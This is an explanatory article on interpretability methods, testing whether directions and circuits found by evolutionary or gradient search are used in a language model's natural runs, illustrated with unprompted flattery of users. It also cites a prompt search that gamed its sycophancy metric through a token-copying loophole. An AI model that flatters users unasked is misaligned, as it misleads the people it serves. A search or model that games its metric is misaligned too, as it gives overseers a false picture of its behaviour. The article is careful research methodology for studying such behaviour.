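# Testing whether circuits found by evolutionary search occur in a language model's unprompted behaviour

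## What is an evolved circuit, and when would it count as natural?

The natural-occurrence test is a method in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers first use a search procedure to find a set of components, or a pattern of internal numbers, that produces a chosen behaviour in a language model when they isolate it or switch it on. The test then checks whether the same components or pattern are at work when the model shows that behaviour without being asked to and without any intervention.

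Suppose a model flatters its users, and a researcher runs a search and finds an internal pattern that makes every reply flattering when she adds it to the model's computation. She has found a cause of flattery, but she doesn't yet know whether it also causes the flattery that ordinary users get. No published study appears to have fully tested this for anything found by evolutionary search, though related experiments cover parts of the test.

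### Activations, directions and circuits

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a text. Many of these are in the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. The layers do this through attention heads, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage and colleagues, introduced this picture, and *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (2026) summarizes it by describing heads as reading from and writing to a shared stream.

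A direction is a unit vector in the space of activations. If h is the residual stream at some position and v is a direction, the dot product h·v measures how far h extends along v. A researcher can also push the model along v, without changing its weights, by replacing h with h + s·v, where the number s sets the strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) applies this formula to one layer's output at every step of text generation. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several reports that the results depend heavily on the strength, and that one fixed strength often works poorly across different inputs.

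A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections proposed as the cause of a behaviour. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) notes that definitions vary, with some researchers treating single attention heads as circuits and others searching for whole subgraphs of the model's computation. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes the usual target as a minimal subgraph that preserves performance on a task, and warns that the result can be very sensitive to the performance measure and the threshold. What counts as a flattery circuit, for example, therefore always depends on how flattery is measured and how much error is allowed.

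Researchers check such proposals by interfering with the model. Ablation removes a component or a direction from a run to see what depends on it. Ablating a direction, given by a unit vector v, means replacing the activation h with h − (h·v)v, which leaves nothing along v. Patching replaces activations in one run with activations from another. Suppose the model gushes about a poem a user posts, but replies drily when the user presents the same poem as a stranger's work. If copying one attention head's output from the dry run into the gushing run stops the gushing, that head contributed to it.

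### How evolutionary search finds a direction

An evolutionary search needs a format for its candidates and a fitness function, which scores them for ranking. In the flattery example, a candidate is a vector added to the model's activations at some layer. To score it, the researcher adds it while the model answers fifty prompts, has a second model rate the answers for flattery, and subtracts a penalty if they are garbled. The search keeps the best candidates, combines them, makes random changes (mutation), and scores the new batch. After a few hundred rounds, the researcher scales the best candidate to length one to get an evolved direction.

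The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, CMA-ES, is a widely used algorithm for candidates that are lists of real numbers. From one round to the next it keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution, from which it draws a fresh population each time. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, writes the draw as

x = m + σ·z,

where z is random noise with mean zero and covariance matrix C. The mean m is the centre of the cloud of candidates, the step size σ sets its overall scale, and C sets its shape.

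The mean, m, is the simplest to update. The algorithm ranks the candidates, takes roughly the best half, and moves m to their weighted average, giving higher-ranked candidates more weight.

The shape takes more work. In its basic form, with positive weights only, the rule is

C ← (1 − c₁ − c₂)·C + c₁·p pᵀ + c₂·Σ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ.

Here yᵢ is the step from the old mean to the i-th best candidate (divided by σ), wᵢ is that candidate's weight, and c₁ and c₂ are small learning rates. The last term stretches the cloud along steps that did well in the current round. The vector p, which Hansen calls the evolution path, is a fading sum of the mean's recent moves. Opposite moves cancel in this sum, so p can be used to tell steady progress from zigzagging. The steps of a single round can't be used this way, because y yᵀ is the same matrix for a step and its exact reverse.

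A similar path controls σ. The algorithm compares the path's length with its average length under random selection. If the path is longer, successive moves point the same way and fewer, larger steps would cover the same ground, so σ grows. If it is shorter, the moves undo each other, so σ shrinks. *Model-free front-to-end training of a large high performance laser neural network* (2025) illustrates the result on a test function, where the cloud first lengthens towards the better scores and then contracts around the optimum.

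None of these updates uses a gradient, which describes how the score would change with a small change in each coordinate. Hansen points out that the algorithm depends only on the ranking of the scores, so any rescaling that keeps their order leaves the search unchanged. A search without gradients suits behaviours like flattery, where a judge scores finished text and there may be no convenient gradient.

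CMA-ES works badly on very long lists of numbers. Models of about seven billion parameters commonly have a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, which gives C about 8.4 million distinct entries. Hansen's recommended value for c₁ is about 2/n² for n dimensions, or about one part in eight million per round at that width. *Hyper-ES* (2026) makes the general point that estimating the covariance is meaningful only when the population supplies enough signal for the number of dimensions.

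One remedy is separable CMA-ES, which adapts only the diagonal of C. Another is to search a smaller space. *Projection-Free Evolution Strategies for Continuous Prompt Search* (2026) describes BBT, which does this for continuous prompts, vectors used in place of words in a model's input. BBT fixes a random matrix A in advance, and CMA-ES then searches only over short vectors x. Each candidate is a starting point plus A·x. If a researcher found a flattery direction this way, the random choice of A would have limited which directions she could find.

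A more basic reason to doubt that an evolved direction is natural is that the fitness function in the example doesn't measure whether the model ever reaches the state the direction creates. Two directions that make replies equally flattering and equally coherent rank equally, even if one is how the model ordinarily produces flattery and no user's message has ever activated the other.

### Masks: the case of PATCHES

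A search can also look for a set of components, producing a mask that lists which heads and MLPs to keep while the researcher patches out everything else. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) of the University of Amsterdam built PATCHES, an algorithm that finds masks with CMA-ES.

Van Breda and Acar studied NeSymReS, a transformer for symbolic regression rather than a language model in the ordinary sense. It takes a table of numerical inputs and outputs and writes, token by token, a formula that fits them. They wanted to explain how it writes a particular operator, such as sin. For each operator, they collected 500 expressions that the model reconstructs correctly, used 100 for the search and held back 400 to test whether the circuits generalised.

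A candidate in PATCHES has one number between 0 and 1 for each head and MLP in the model's encoder, the half that processes the table. Any component whose number exceeds 0.5 is out. The search minimises

F(C) = |C| + 100·Σ max(0, Tᵢ − Sᵢ(C)),

where C now stands for the circuit and |C| for the number of components in it, Sᵢ(C) is its performance on some measure, and Tᵢ is the threshold for that measure. When the measure is accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, falling one percentage point below the threshold costs exactly as much as keeping one more component. Performance above the threshold makes no difference to the score. With 40 candidates a round for 250 rounds, each search tried about 10,000 masks.

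Excluding a component from the circuit means replacing its output, and the replacement depends on the type of patching. Mean patching uses the component's average output over 1,000 training equations. Resample patching uses its output on altered versions of the same equation, with other operators in place of the target.

Van Breda and Acar then put each circuit through three checks:

- Faithfulness: with everything outside the circuit patched, performance has to stay within 10 percentage points of the full model's.
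- Completeness: with the circuit patched and the rest left running, performance has to fall below 25%.
- Minimality: starting from the circuit alone, patching any one of its components has to cause a noticeable loss.

The sine circuit under mean patching is the procedure's best result. The full model has sin among its top three guesses 100% of the time, and this falls to zero when every component is patched. PATCHES found a circuit of 57 components that restores the figure to 100% by itself, while the rest of the model scores zero without them.

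Across eight operators, 13 of 28 circuits passed all three checks. Some of the failures come from the patching rather than the search. Under resample patching, addition stays among the top three guesses 99% of the time even when every component is patched, so no circuit could pass for completeness on that measure. The circuits are also large, with 47 to 91 components. Van Breda and Acar give this as 40% to 78% of the model, so the total must be near 117. They attribute the size to the model's vocabulary of only about 20 tokens, which they think forces it to spread its work across many components.

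One behaviour can have several circuits. For sine alone, five combinations of patching type and performance measure gave five circuits, each with 52 to 69 components. For one broader class of formulas, the search found a circuit that still passes the checks, in most combinations, when a researcher swaps two of its heads for three others.

A PATCHES circuit is natural in one sense, because a mask adds nothing to the model and every component in the circuit already runs on every input. But those components may not do the same work when the other half of the model is also running, and some results raise this doubt. Under mean patching, the logarithm circuit's top prediction is log 66% of the time, against 31% for the full model. Read literally, the faithfulness criterion uses the absolute difference and should reject a gain of 35 points, yet van Breda and Acar count the circuit among the 13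 correct ones. They also tested circuits on 100 equations where the full model had missed the right operator, and some circuits recovered it in up to 23.2% of them.

Van Breda and Acar interpret these gains as a sign that the circuits are specialised and do better without unrelated computation around them. They may be right, but a circuit that gives better answers alone than the whole model does is also evidence that masking changes the computation. A faithfulness score from masked runs therefore cannot replace evidence about ordinary runs. The completeness check comes closer to providing that evidence because the rest of the model keeps running, but it is crude, since patching any 57 of the roughly 117 components would probably ruin the prediction of sin.

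### Added directions, and a search that changes the weights

Unlike a mask, an added direction may give later layers a state outside their natural range, because the vector h + s·v need not resemble anything the model computes from text.

A direction can also be computed from a model's activations, without a search. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues take pairs of examples, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite, and average the differences between the residual streams that the two produce. For flattery, the pairs might be a gushing and a plain reply to the same message. The resulting contrastive direction is built entirely from activations that the model computed while reading text. This doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it flatters somebody unasked, but it does tie the direction to states the model reaches.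 An evolved direction has no such tie, because it is selected only for its score.

Some evolutionary searches change the weights instead, and these need separate treatment. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) tried to make a robot carry objects higher. They used OpenVLA-OFT, a seven-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. With separable CMA-ES, they searched over an adapter, a small add-on to the weights with between 8 and 384 adjustable numbers. Each candidate's fitness was its average carry height in successful runs, on a standardised scale, minus a penalty if its success rate fell below 90%.

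The evolved adapter, with 256 numbers, raised carry height by 120 mm and 135 mm on the two training tasks, with 92% success. On eight other tasks, success dropped from 96% to 24%. An adapter of the same size trained with GRPO, a gradient-based method, gained less height (85 mm and 44 mm) but had 54% success on the eight other tasks. The comparison is tentative because these are simulations with one training run per configuration, and CMA-ES, the evolutionary method, had a larger training budget.

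The adapter makes a different model, which matters for the natural-occurrence test. Running the adapted robot with no further interference shows what the adapted weights do. To find out whether the adapter strengthened something that was already there, one would have to look for it in runs of the original weights. Evolved adapters of different sizes also changed the weights in quite different directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones), against 0.41 for GRPO.

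### Natural runs and unprompted behaviour

A natural run is one in which the model processes text that the search did not choose, with no intervention on its activations. The choice of text matters because a search fits its result to the prompts it uses for scoring. A direction that scored highest on fifty messages about poetry might match the model's activity only on those messages.

Unprompted behaviour is behaviour that appears in a natural run whose prompt does not ask for it. Suppose a user pastes in a poem and asks what metre it is in, and the model tells her she is a rare talent before answering that the poem is in iambic tetrameter. The compliment is unprompted flattery. It would be requested flattery if she had written "say something nice about my poem", or if the company running the service had instructed the model to compliment every customer. A prompt can also fall in between,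 as when a user hints at wanting praise by writing "I think this is the best thing I've ever done, what metre is it?"

A model that follows instructions will write compliments or limericks on request, and it may do both through the same general mechanism for following instructions. If an evolved direction matched the model's activity only when compliments were requested, the match would be weak evidence about why the model flatters people who asked only about metre. PATCHES cannot help with this problem because it studies a symbolic-regression model. Such a model writes sin when its input data fit a sine function, and nothing in that setting corresponds to writing it unasked.

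### Four claims

People who say that an evolved direction "occurs naturally" could mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

Presence, the weakest criterion, means that activations vary along the direction in natural runs. Across a few thousand ordinary conversations, h·v is sometimes high and sometimes low. Almost any direction, even a random one, will pass if any variation is enough, so presence is little evidence until we compare the variation along v with the variation along a random direction.

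Association means that h·v varies with the behaviour. For example, in replies to users who ask about metre, h·v is higher when the reply flatters. This is more interesting than variation alone, but the direction might be tracking something that accompanies flattery, such as an enthusiastic tone in the user's message.

In the PATCHES study, components outside a circuit carried information that the circuit did not need. Van Breda and Acar trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a single component's activations whether an equation contains a given operator. For sine under mean patching, the probes averaged 94% accuracy on components inside the circuit and 93% on components outside it. The two groups differed significantly only for the logarithm. With ten components in each group, the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but accuracy outside the circuit is still high,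 and the sine circuit works well with those components patched out.

Use means that the behaviour depends on the direction. To test this, the researcher ablates v while the model answers the metre questions and checks whether flattery becomes rarer than in the same runs without ablation. Only the runs without ablation are natural, and they provide the baseline. The answer about the metre should remain intact, because if ablation turns the whole reply into nonsense, the flattery disappears too and the researcher learns nothing about it.

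The strongest claim is that the natural and evolved cases share a mechanism, meaning that the later computation is the same in both. For example, adding the evolved direction at layer 12 might activate two heads in layer 18, which then make words of praise more likely. In natural runs, the model might also depend on that direction at layer 12 but pass the information through other heads, using an intermediate estimate of the user's mood. Ablating the direction at layer 12 would reduce flattery in both cases, so the researcher would need to patch the later components in both kinds of run to see that the routes differ.

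*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field as having moved through similar questions, from whether a model encodes a property, to whether a component causes a behaviour, to which algorithm connects the input to the behaviour. The fourth claim builds on the last question by requiring the algorithm to be the same in two different sets of runs.

Which of these conditions a circuit must meet depends on the purpose. Detecting when the model is flattering a user requires only association, provided it holds up on new conversations. Removing the habit by ablating the direction requires use. Studying the evolved direction in the laboratory and reporting the findings as an account of how the model flatters its users requires the shared mechanism. A mask automatically has presence because its components run on every input, but the presence of an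 evolved direction has to be shown.

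## Why might a direction that works never appear in natural runs?

A score based only on a model's output doesn't show whether the model flattered through the mechanism it normally uses or through one that ordinary text never activates. Researchers who evolved electronic circuits had the same problem more than twenty years ago.

### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output repeats at a steady frequency, from ten transistors. A computer set the switches between the transistors, ran each candidate as a physical circuit and scored its output. Rewarding only oscillation had failed because a network of transistors hardly ever oscillates by chance, so Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was noise.

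Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits did not oscillate stably. They amplified radio waves from nearby computers, and the waves were steady enough over the two-millisecond sampling period to earn a good score. The tracks of the circuit board served as an aerial, although Layzell had supplied only transistors as components.

The radio didn't do the task and scored well only because the score was flawed. An evolved flattery direction may produce good flattery, so another of Layzell's results is a closer parallel. Some evolved oscillators worked until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Their output had been correct, but no engineer would have guessed from it that they needed the soldering iron to be plugged in.

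### How interventions leave the natural region

At any layer, the activations a model computes from ordinary text occupy some region of activation space. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, asked whether common interventions keep activations inside that region. They begin with a proof about patching coordinates, which means combining some of the numbers in an activation from one run with the remaining numbers from another.

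Suppose the natural region is a disc of radius r centred on zero. One run gives the point (r, 0) and another gives (0, r), both on the edge of the disc. Combining the first coordinate of the first run with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r). This point is √(r² + r²) = r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge.

More generally, if every such combination stays inside a region, the region must contain every combination of the values that its coordinates can take. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes has this property. For other convex shapes, the proof shows that some pairs of points, though not necessarily most, combine to give a point outside the shape. If points are spread evenly over a disc, combining a random pair gives a point outside it about 9% of the time.

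Adding a direction can more easily move an activation outside the region where natural activations lie. If natural activations all lie within some finite distance of the centre, then adding any direction v to an activation h gives a point h + s·v outside that region once the scale s is large enough.

Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models, using three methods. One is mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between a model's average activations in two conditions, much as contrastive directions do. Another replaces an activation with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the activation as a combination of a few features and then rebuilds it from them.

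Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds its direction by gradient descent. The researcher starts from a hypothesis that the model keeps track of some variable, such as which of two names came first in a sentence. She takes the activation h from one run and h′ from a run where the variable has another value, and replaces h with

h + (h′·v − h·v)v.

The new activation has the same component along v as h′ and is otherwise unchanged. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts v until the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. If the variable needs several dimensions, DAS learns a new set of coordinates and swaps a block of them. Success is usually measured by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted output. Standard DAS training scores v only by the output, so, like an evolutionary search, it doesn't test whether v appears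 in natural runs.

Grant and colleagues tested mean-difference patching on 100 contexts at four token positions in each layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the sparse autoencoder on 2,000 activations, and DAS on 1,000. Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average movement that turns one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, the distance between intervened and natural activations exceeded a baseline that compared natural activations with each other.

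They don't conclude that the three methods are invalid, and none of the interventions was evolved. But the mean-difference result is a reason to be cautious about evolved directions. Even a vector computed entirely from natural activations moved the model away from them, and there is less reason to expect a vector selected only for its score to keep the model close.

### When does the divergence matter?

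Some divergence is harmless. Suppose the next step in the model multiplies the activation h by a matrix W. The null space of W is the set of vectors n for which Wn = 0. Adding such a vector to h doesn't change the result, because W(h + n) = Wh + Wn = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to any later computation ψ and any set X of activations, defining the behavioural null space as the set of vectors v for which ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X.

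In one example, two quantities, a and b, rise and fall together in natural runs, but later layers use only the sign of b. Patching a low positive b into a run with a high a creates a combination that no text produces, but the output stays the same because b is still positive. Whether this is harmless depends on the claim being tested, since a change that cancels out before the output may still matter to someone studying the layers in between.

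Divergence is pernicious, in their terms, when it activates a hidden pathway, a computation that natural runs don't use. Grant and colleagues construct a network where this happens. It has four inputs and three units, and each unit outputs its total, or zero if the total is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

If the outputs add up to more than zero, the network assigns the input to class A. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which scores 0.25 through unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which scores 0.5 through unit 2. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and both score zero. Unit 3 outputs zero for all four.

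The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 now output 0, but unit 3 outputs 0.5, so the network answers A. No natural input activates unit 3, but a researcher who saw only the answer might think she had found how the network recognises A.

With the same vector added, the other B activation instead scores 0.25 through unit 1, which natural A inputs do use. So the same direction can work through a hidden pathway on one prompt and a natural unit on another.

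Grant and colleagues add a less convincing check. They move the intervened activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, find that the network no longer answers A, and conclude that divergence caused the effect. But the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, and this average scores zero. The check would therefore remove the effect even where the intervention worked through unit 1.

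A hidden pathway can also cause trouble that doesn't show up at first. An extended version of the network has a third class, C, and an extra value supplied by the context. With natural activations, the network never answers C while this value is below 1. After the intervention, it answers C once the value passes 0.75. Anyone who tested the intervention only in contexts where the value was below 0.75 would think it safe.

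Grant and colleagues then tried to reduce the divergence by adding a penalty to DAS training for the distance between each patched activation and an average of natural activations that share the intended values of the variables. In a seven-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without reducing accuracy. On synthetic data, training on the penalty alone cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. So there were directions closer to natural activity that training on behaviour alone had not found.

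Across 30 training runs on synthetic data, greater divergence was also correlated with lower accuracy on classes outside the training set. An evolutionary search could include a similar penalty in its fitness function. But Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out.

### Can a patch succeed through a route the model doesn't use?

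The networks in those examples are artificial, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that something similar happens in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

For a patch along v to work, h·v must differ between the two runs, and a push along v must change the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that a direction can get these two properties from separate components. Activations vary along the disconnected component, but it lies in the null space of everything that follows. The output would respond to changes along the dormant component, but natural activations hardly vary along it. When a researcher patches along the sum of the two, the variation in the disconnected component pushes the activation along the dormant one.

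They illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes from the third number. Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third number would also have given 5, but this patch left it unchanged and worked through the second, which is zero in every natural run.

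The experiment on GPT-2 uses sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 write into the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to pick the other name. It had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8, which sits between the two groups. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS twice, once on that MLP's internal activations and once on the residual stream after layer 8.

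They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, as a difference in logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities). A reduction of 100% leaves the two names level on average, and a larger reduction makes the model favour the wrong one. They then removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect later computation. For the MLP, this is the part in the null space of its output matrix. The residual stream has no such null space, so they used the directions that three important later heads don't read.

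| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The DAS direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The MLP direction has a sizeable effect, but most of it disappears when a component that can't affect the rest of the model is removed. Replacing the entire MLP activation with its value from the other run slightly strengthens the correct answer. The effect was measured on test sentences whose names, objects and templates were absent from training, so overfitting doesn't explain it. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. This suggests that the effect depends on the layer's position in the model rather than on anything the layer has learned.

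In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as discoveries about how networks spread information across many numbers.

Their main argument is that natural activations often vary in directions that later layers ignore (the null space). A direction that follows natural activity may therefore have a part in the null space, so finding one proves nothing. To demonstrate this, they apply the null-space check to the third number in the three-number network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the true carrier of the signal. After they remove the ignored part, patching 5 into 1 gives 1.8, only 20% of the original effect.

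The general argument is sound, but the demonstration depends on scaling. Removing the ignored part shortens the vector, and the figure of 1.8 comes from using the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the vector spans, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length one, and the result is then 5 again. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 this way, because a network with one output has only one direction that affects it. The small network therefore can't be used to test whether the check distinguishes the two kinds of direction. The GPT-2 results are better evidence, since there the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect and the MLP direction doesn't.

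Wu and colleagues also think the effect in the MLP is too weak to count. The patch switched the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, on a task where GPT-2 is right 91.6% of the time. They add that a percentage reduction can mislead. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured reduction is about 50%, although the answer stays the same.

That is true in general, but GPT-2 starts with a much stronger preference for the correct name, at average odds of about 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction brings these to roughly 6 to 1, which weakens the preference but doesn't reverse it. Makelov and colleagues expected few reversals because several heads supply the signal and they patched only one component.

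Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to a further experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair, so a direction could pass by forcing the other answer without representing anything about places. This objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where the two groups agree on the numbers. Wu and colleagues' own DAS runs reached an accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP.

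The remaining disagreement is about interpretation. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the position of the name and cancel each other out, in which case a patch along one of them would disrupt the cancellation. They consider this less likely, partly because it would be surprising if strong signals cancelled almost exactly in layer after layer, and partly because random weights produce the same effect. Grant and colleagues, who give a worked example of such cancellation, also doubt that it is common in practice.

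For the natural-occurrence test, the result for the whole MLP matters more than the choice of word. Under either interpretation, the MLP's natural activations don't produce the contribution that the patch does. Makelov and colleagues therefore show that an intervention can succeed, even on new sentences, through a contribution that doesn't occur in natural runs. Wu and colleagues show that finding a null-space component in a direction is not enough to diagnose this problem, and that directions trained on a single example don't locate anything.

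### What this means for ablation and for added directions

Ablation can have the same problem. In the three-number network, ablating (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output falls to zero. The researcher would conclude that the network depends on this direction, although the signal still travels only through the third number. The output falls because the ablation moves the second number away from zero, which cancels the signal. Makelov and colleagues note that their reasoning applies to interventions of this form.

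Because of the disconnected half, natural activations vary along this direction as x changes. The direction could therefore satisfy the weaker criteria of presence and association, and appear to satisfy use, without playing any part in the natural computation.

An added direction can affect the output without the disconnected half. A patch can only pass on differences that exist between natural runs, so it does nothing along a purely dormant direction. Adding s·v creates a change whether or not natural runs contain one. In the same network, adding s to the second number raises the output by 2s, while adding s to the third raises it by s. A search for the vector of length one with the largest effect would find about (0, 0.89, 0.45), which consists mostly of the second number, the one that never changes in natural runs. A purely dormant direction would at least fail the check for presence.

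### Why a search might find natural directions anyway

There is also a good argument that a search for strong effects would tend to find directions that do appear in natural runs. Training has shaped a model's later layers to respond to what the earlier layers write, so the directions that earlier layers write to may be the ones that most easily change behaviour. Penalising garbled text could also steer the search towards natural directions, if unnatural activations tend to produce garbled text.

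The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 supports this argument. Although DAS found it using only the model's outputs, it had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the attention of the three later heads is most sensitive, compared with around 0.03 expected for random directions. In runs without intervention, activations along the DAS direction clearly separated sentences by the position of the repeated name, and the heads that supply this information were writing to it. Makelov and colleagues recommend running such searches in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers pass on at a token position goes through it.

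This is one task in one small model, though, and DAS has an advantage over evolutionary search because it patches differences between natural runs. A direction along which natural activations never vary has no effect under DAS and can't be selected, but a search over added vectors could select it. That search may also have several directions with the same effect to choose from, only some of which occur in natural runs.

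Whether evolutionary search finds hidden pathways more or less often than gradient search appears to be an open question. None of the activation experiments described above used evolutionary search. Tcheng and Zhu's comparison of evolved and gradient-trained adapters comes closest, but those adapters changed a robot model's weights rather than its activations directly.

Search methods other than evolution also exploit loopholes. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the researchers working with them, and argue that such surprises are common to complex learning systems. Whether a model has a hidden pathway also depends on its weights and on the permitted intervention, which can be the same whether or not the search is evolutionary.

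Gradient search and CMA-ES could still tend to find different directions. Gradient search makes small improvements from a single point. CMA-ES compares the scores of many candidates spread over a region, which may favour directions whose neighbours also score well. This would make evolved directions more likely to appear in natural runs only if the directions that appear there have better-scoring neighbours than hidden pathways do, and none of these studies tested that.

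## How should the test be designed?

A researcher testing whether a model uses an evolved direction in natural runs has many choices, such as which layer to read and which replies to count as flattery. If she makes them after seeing the results, she can usually find some version of the test that the direction passes. It is safer to fix the direction and the measurement first, then collect and label natural runs, and interfere with the model only at the end.

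### Settling the direction and the measure

She first saves the vector v, its sign, the layer and token positions where the search added it, the strength s, and every prompt the search used for scoring, and she keeps these fixed during the test. Suppose she ran the search ten times with different random seeds and got ten directions. If each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. She should therefore pick one direction by its fitness alone, or test all ten and report all ten results. Trying every layer also raises the chance of a lucky pass.

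Next she fixes how to measure a match and what score counts as one. A simple measure of association is the chance that h·v is higher in a random run with flattery than in a random run without it. A score of 50% means no association, and 100% means perfect separation. She should set the threshold using a null distribution, the range of scores expected if v is unrelated to natural flattery.

The researcher should also record the size of the difference. If replies in the search became flattering only at s = 8, and h·v is only 0.4 higher in natural runs with flattery than in those without, the natural difference is 5% of the artificial one. The association could be real but too small to explain much of the behaviour.

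Where she reads h·v also matters. Once the model has written "you are a rare talent", later activations will reflect the compliment, so a high value there may be a result of the flattery rather than a cause. She can avoid this by reading h·v at the few fixed tokens that chat models have between the user's message and the reply, which mark the end of one turn and the start of the next. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zurich, reads activations at these tokens for the related reason that they are the same for every prompt, while the words of the reply vary from run to run.

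### Natural runs that the search has not seen

The researcher should take test conversations from a different source than the fifty scoring prompts, leave out those prompts and any near-duplicates, and include subjects that the search didn't cover, such as recipes and cover letters. If all fifty scoring prompts were about poetry, for example, v may partly be a poetry direction, and testing on more messages about poetry wouldn't expose this.

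Akar's thesis describes a gradient-guided search for a string of tokens that makes a model answer in German when the string follows the user's prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, a string trained on 20 prompts worked on 90% of them but on only 73% of 30 new ones. In Qwen3-1.7B the figures were 95% and 80%, and in Llama-3.2-3B there was no drop. These are small samples, but testing on the training prompts would probably have overstated how well the method works in two of the three models.

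Leakage can also happen when a researcher uses the same held-out examples to make choices and to report results. Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, search for prompts that make models less sycophantic. They choose prompts by their performance on validation data and report results on validation splits. If these are the same examples, the results favour prompts that happened to do well on them. A researcher who wants to tune anything on natural runs, such as her instructions for labelling flattery, should set some runs aside for that.

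The labels should come from a judge other than the fitness function. If the model that scored the search mistakes enthusiasm for flattery, the search will find a direction for enthusiasm, and the same model will then label enthusiastic natural replies as flattery. The direction will seem to match the labels very well, although neither has much to do with flattery. Human raters with a written definition would avoid this, provided they don't see h·v while rating.

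Saini and colleagues found that a search can exploit the way its score is measured. They defined sycophancy as agreeing with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong, and measured it by checking which of two lettered answers the model found more probable. The sycophantic answer was often (A). Some of the prompts their search found contained a "b", which made (B) more likely because models tend to copy tokens from their context. The score improved, but the model's reasoning may not have changed. Shuffling the letters or having a second judge read free-text answers could have exposed the problem.

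Their target is also ambiguous. They treat a sycophancy rate of 50% as neutral, but a model that ignored the question and guessed would also score 50%. Their prompts came very close to this rate in two of three models.

### Comparing runs, then ablating

The researcher compares h·v in runs with and without flattery. Both groups of runs need the same mix of topics, because if the model flatters poets more than it flatters taxpayers, a poetry direction will appear to track flattery. The researcher also needs to use messages of similar length and measure h·v at the same token positions, because activations can change with the amount of preceding text.

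She can sample 20 replies to each of several hundred messages and check whether h·v just before the reply predicts how many of the 20 contain flattery. Because the model samples its words at random, it can flatter in one reply to a message and not in another, but h·v before the first word is the same for both and can't distinguish them. To compare two such replies, she can measure h·v at the last token before the compliment and at the same position in the reply without one.

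Matching can be too close. An enthusiastic message may cause the model to flatter, with v carrying that information to later layers. Matching for the user's tone would then remove the variation the researcher is looking for, so she should report the comparison with and without this matching.

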